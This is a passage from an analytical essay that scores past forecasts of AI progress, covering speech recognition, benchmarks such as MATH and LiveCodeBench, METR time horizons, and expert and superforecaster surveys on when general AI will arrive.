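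Hannun expected researchers to stop publishing papers that only report a lower error rate on a known benchmark, "possibly much sooner" than 2030. In 2025 and 2026 developers were still competing over tenths of a percentage point on the Open ASR Leaderboard. He argued that lower scores had stopped reflecting practical value. That argument has held up better than the forecast, since leading recognisers turned out to copy errors from the reference transcripts.

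The 99% forecast covers captions, interviews, lectures and speeches, with people still checking quality and handling the hardest recordings. In the study of American religious radio, software already did nearly all the transcription, and people transcribed only a tiny sample to check it. One research project isn't enough to establish software's share of transcription across the industry, where some customers pay for human accuracy.

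Hannun thought speech recognition was no longer the bottleneck for voice assistants. Progress would depend on language understanding, such as keeping up a conversation and answering questions on many subjects, and he didn't expect anyone to solve that by 2030. He was right that language understanding was an important obstacle, but it improved faster than he expected. InstructGPT appeared the year after his forecast, and by 2025 judges in short text chats often took a chatbot for a person. Speech recognition may now be the bottleneck again in some homes, since leading systems get about one word in five wrong when the speaker is at a distance and there is moderate noise. Hannun also predicted that by 2030 people would not be controlling augmented-reality glasses by voice or living in homes that respond to every spoken request.

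### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of milestones. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting company. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. In 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%, close to what they had forecast for 2025.

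The forecasts for MMLU, the collection of exam questions, were also too low. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the first year's results were far into the upper tail of the predicted ranges, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

Part of the MMLU error may have come from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range people could enter. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's earlier review, estimated a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the result. For MATH, the same person thought the score would very likely still have exceeded their 95th percentile. Another commenter recalled that the only published MATH scores in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without intermediate reasoning steps. The forecasters had to predict the effect of new methods as well as of larger models.

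The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record on other subjects. Steinhardt's second review compared the tournament's participants with the Hypermind forecasters. The institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that its September 2025 paper also found that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

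The institute's current panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Later sets may be harder, but the result for 2026 can no longer be below 33%.

Forecasts for 2025 were considerably better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. Three of them appear here beside the earlier and later cases:

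| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52% in 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% in 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% |

The forecasts for the other two, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, were close to the results. Counting these and MMLU, five of the eight forecasts were clearly too low, three were about right and none was clearly too high.

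Eight forecasts are a small sample, and several cover the same models. People also tend to write about forecasts that failed strikingly. An earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak evidence of the opposite error, with users expecting slightly more progress than occurred. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate even though scores had recently jumped from 2% to 24%, so a large recent gain doesn't always mislead forecasters.

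### Forecasts of time horizons

The institute's 2026 panel also predicted METR's stricter time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. These medians come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of eight hours |
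|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected progress to slow. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would double twice in the roughly 8.4 months left in the year, reaching 6 hours by the end of December and 8 hours early in 2027. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many respondents may not have taken it into account.

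Even a forecaster who followed the trend predicted too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the one about the 50% horizon already looked too conservative.

### Forecasts that depend on the wording

The same author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. The prediction seemed to have failed after a series of reports that AI had proved obscure theorems. When the author reread it, the result looked more ambiguous, because proving a theorem doesn't mean getting a paper published.

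Wording can also misrepresent a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain the panel would be split could give that answer without thinking the scenario had a 23% chance of coming true. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected.

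### From language to general ability

If progress in language was faster than expected, general AI might also come sooner than expected. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, makes a version of this argument. Its author defines general AI as a system able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The argument relies on three claims, and a fourth would shorten the dates further:

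- Models trained largely on text acquire abilities well beyond writing.
- Their remaining weaknesses, such as losing track during long tasks, are shrinking quickly.
- Known methods can sustain this progress as developers add compute and data.
- AI will speed up AI research.

The scaling hypothesis, which combines the first claim with the third, is that larger networks trained on more data will become generally capable without a fundamentally new idea. Mathematics is good evidence for the first claim. In 2016 researchers expected machines to produce publishable mathematics around 2060, and in 2023 they expected it around 2045, yet AI systems were proving new theorems by 2026. But Levermore found robotics behind schedule in early 2023, and speech recognition has improved slowly while scores in mathematics and programming rose. The evidence is therefore stronger for AI doing office work, most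 of which people do with text and numbers, than for AI doing every task a person can do.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, rejects the hypothesis. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Text generators have since disproved a related doubt that Graves expressed in 2013, but LeCun's claim is about intelligence in general, so fluent text cannot prove or disprove it.

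Many researchers share his view of the methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. In the same poll, 22.3% said general AI already exists. The sample is small, and the answers probably reflect different ideas of what "general AI" means.

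METR's time horizons are the main evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put their doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans on a similar rate, and considers the data before 2024 unreliable because very short tasks are hard to time. However, the tasks are mostly in software, and the horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which is far from reliable.

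In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that even GPT-6 Astra is general AI, as the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. His caution is reasonable because fluent systems can be unreliable. Speech recognisers can invent sentences in noise, and people could hardly tell accurate AI persuaders from inaccurate ones. A convincing answer is therefore poor evidence of general ability, although these findings don't show that the weaknesses will last.

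Astral Codex Ten gives other reasons why the trend might not lead to general AI. Models may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. They may also need to keep learning on the job in a way that written notes can't replace.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that developers can keep up the pace. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Astral Codex Ten also mentions a possible worldwide shortage of compute around 2028. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better algorithms help mainly at larger compute budgets, a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. The supply of new text is another limit. The Epoch index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but this doesn't contradict Ord's forecast, which begins in 2027.

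Researchers are divided on whether AI will speed up its own development. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 of them judged an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% called it likely or quite likely, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expects slower progress on new training methods than on ordinary coding, because each idea takes a large experiment to test. Astral Codex Ten calls the size of AI's effect on its own development one of the biggest gaps in its forecast, and notes that even the AI Futures Project has little confidence in its own model of that effect.

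The resulting forecasts differ widely, partly because their definitions of general AI differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and its median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

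Expectations also differ with people's work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, which may help them notice progress early, but they also work for a company whose success depends on that progress.
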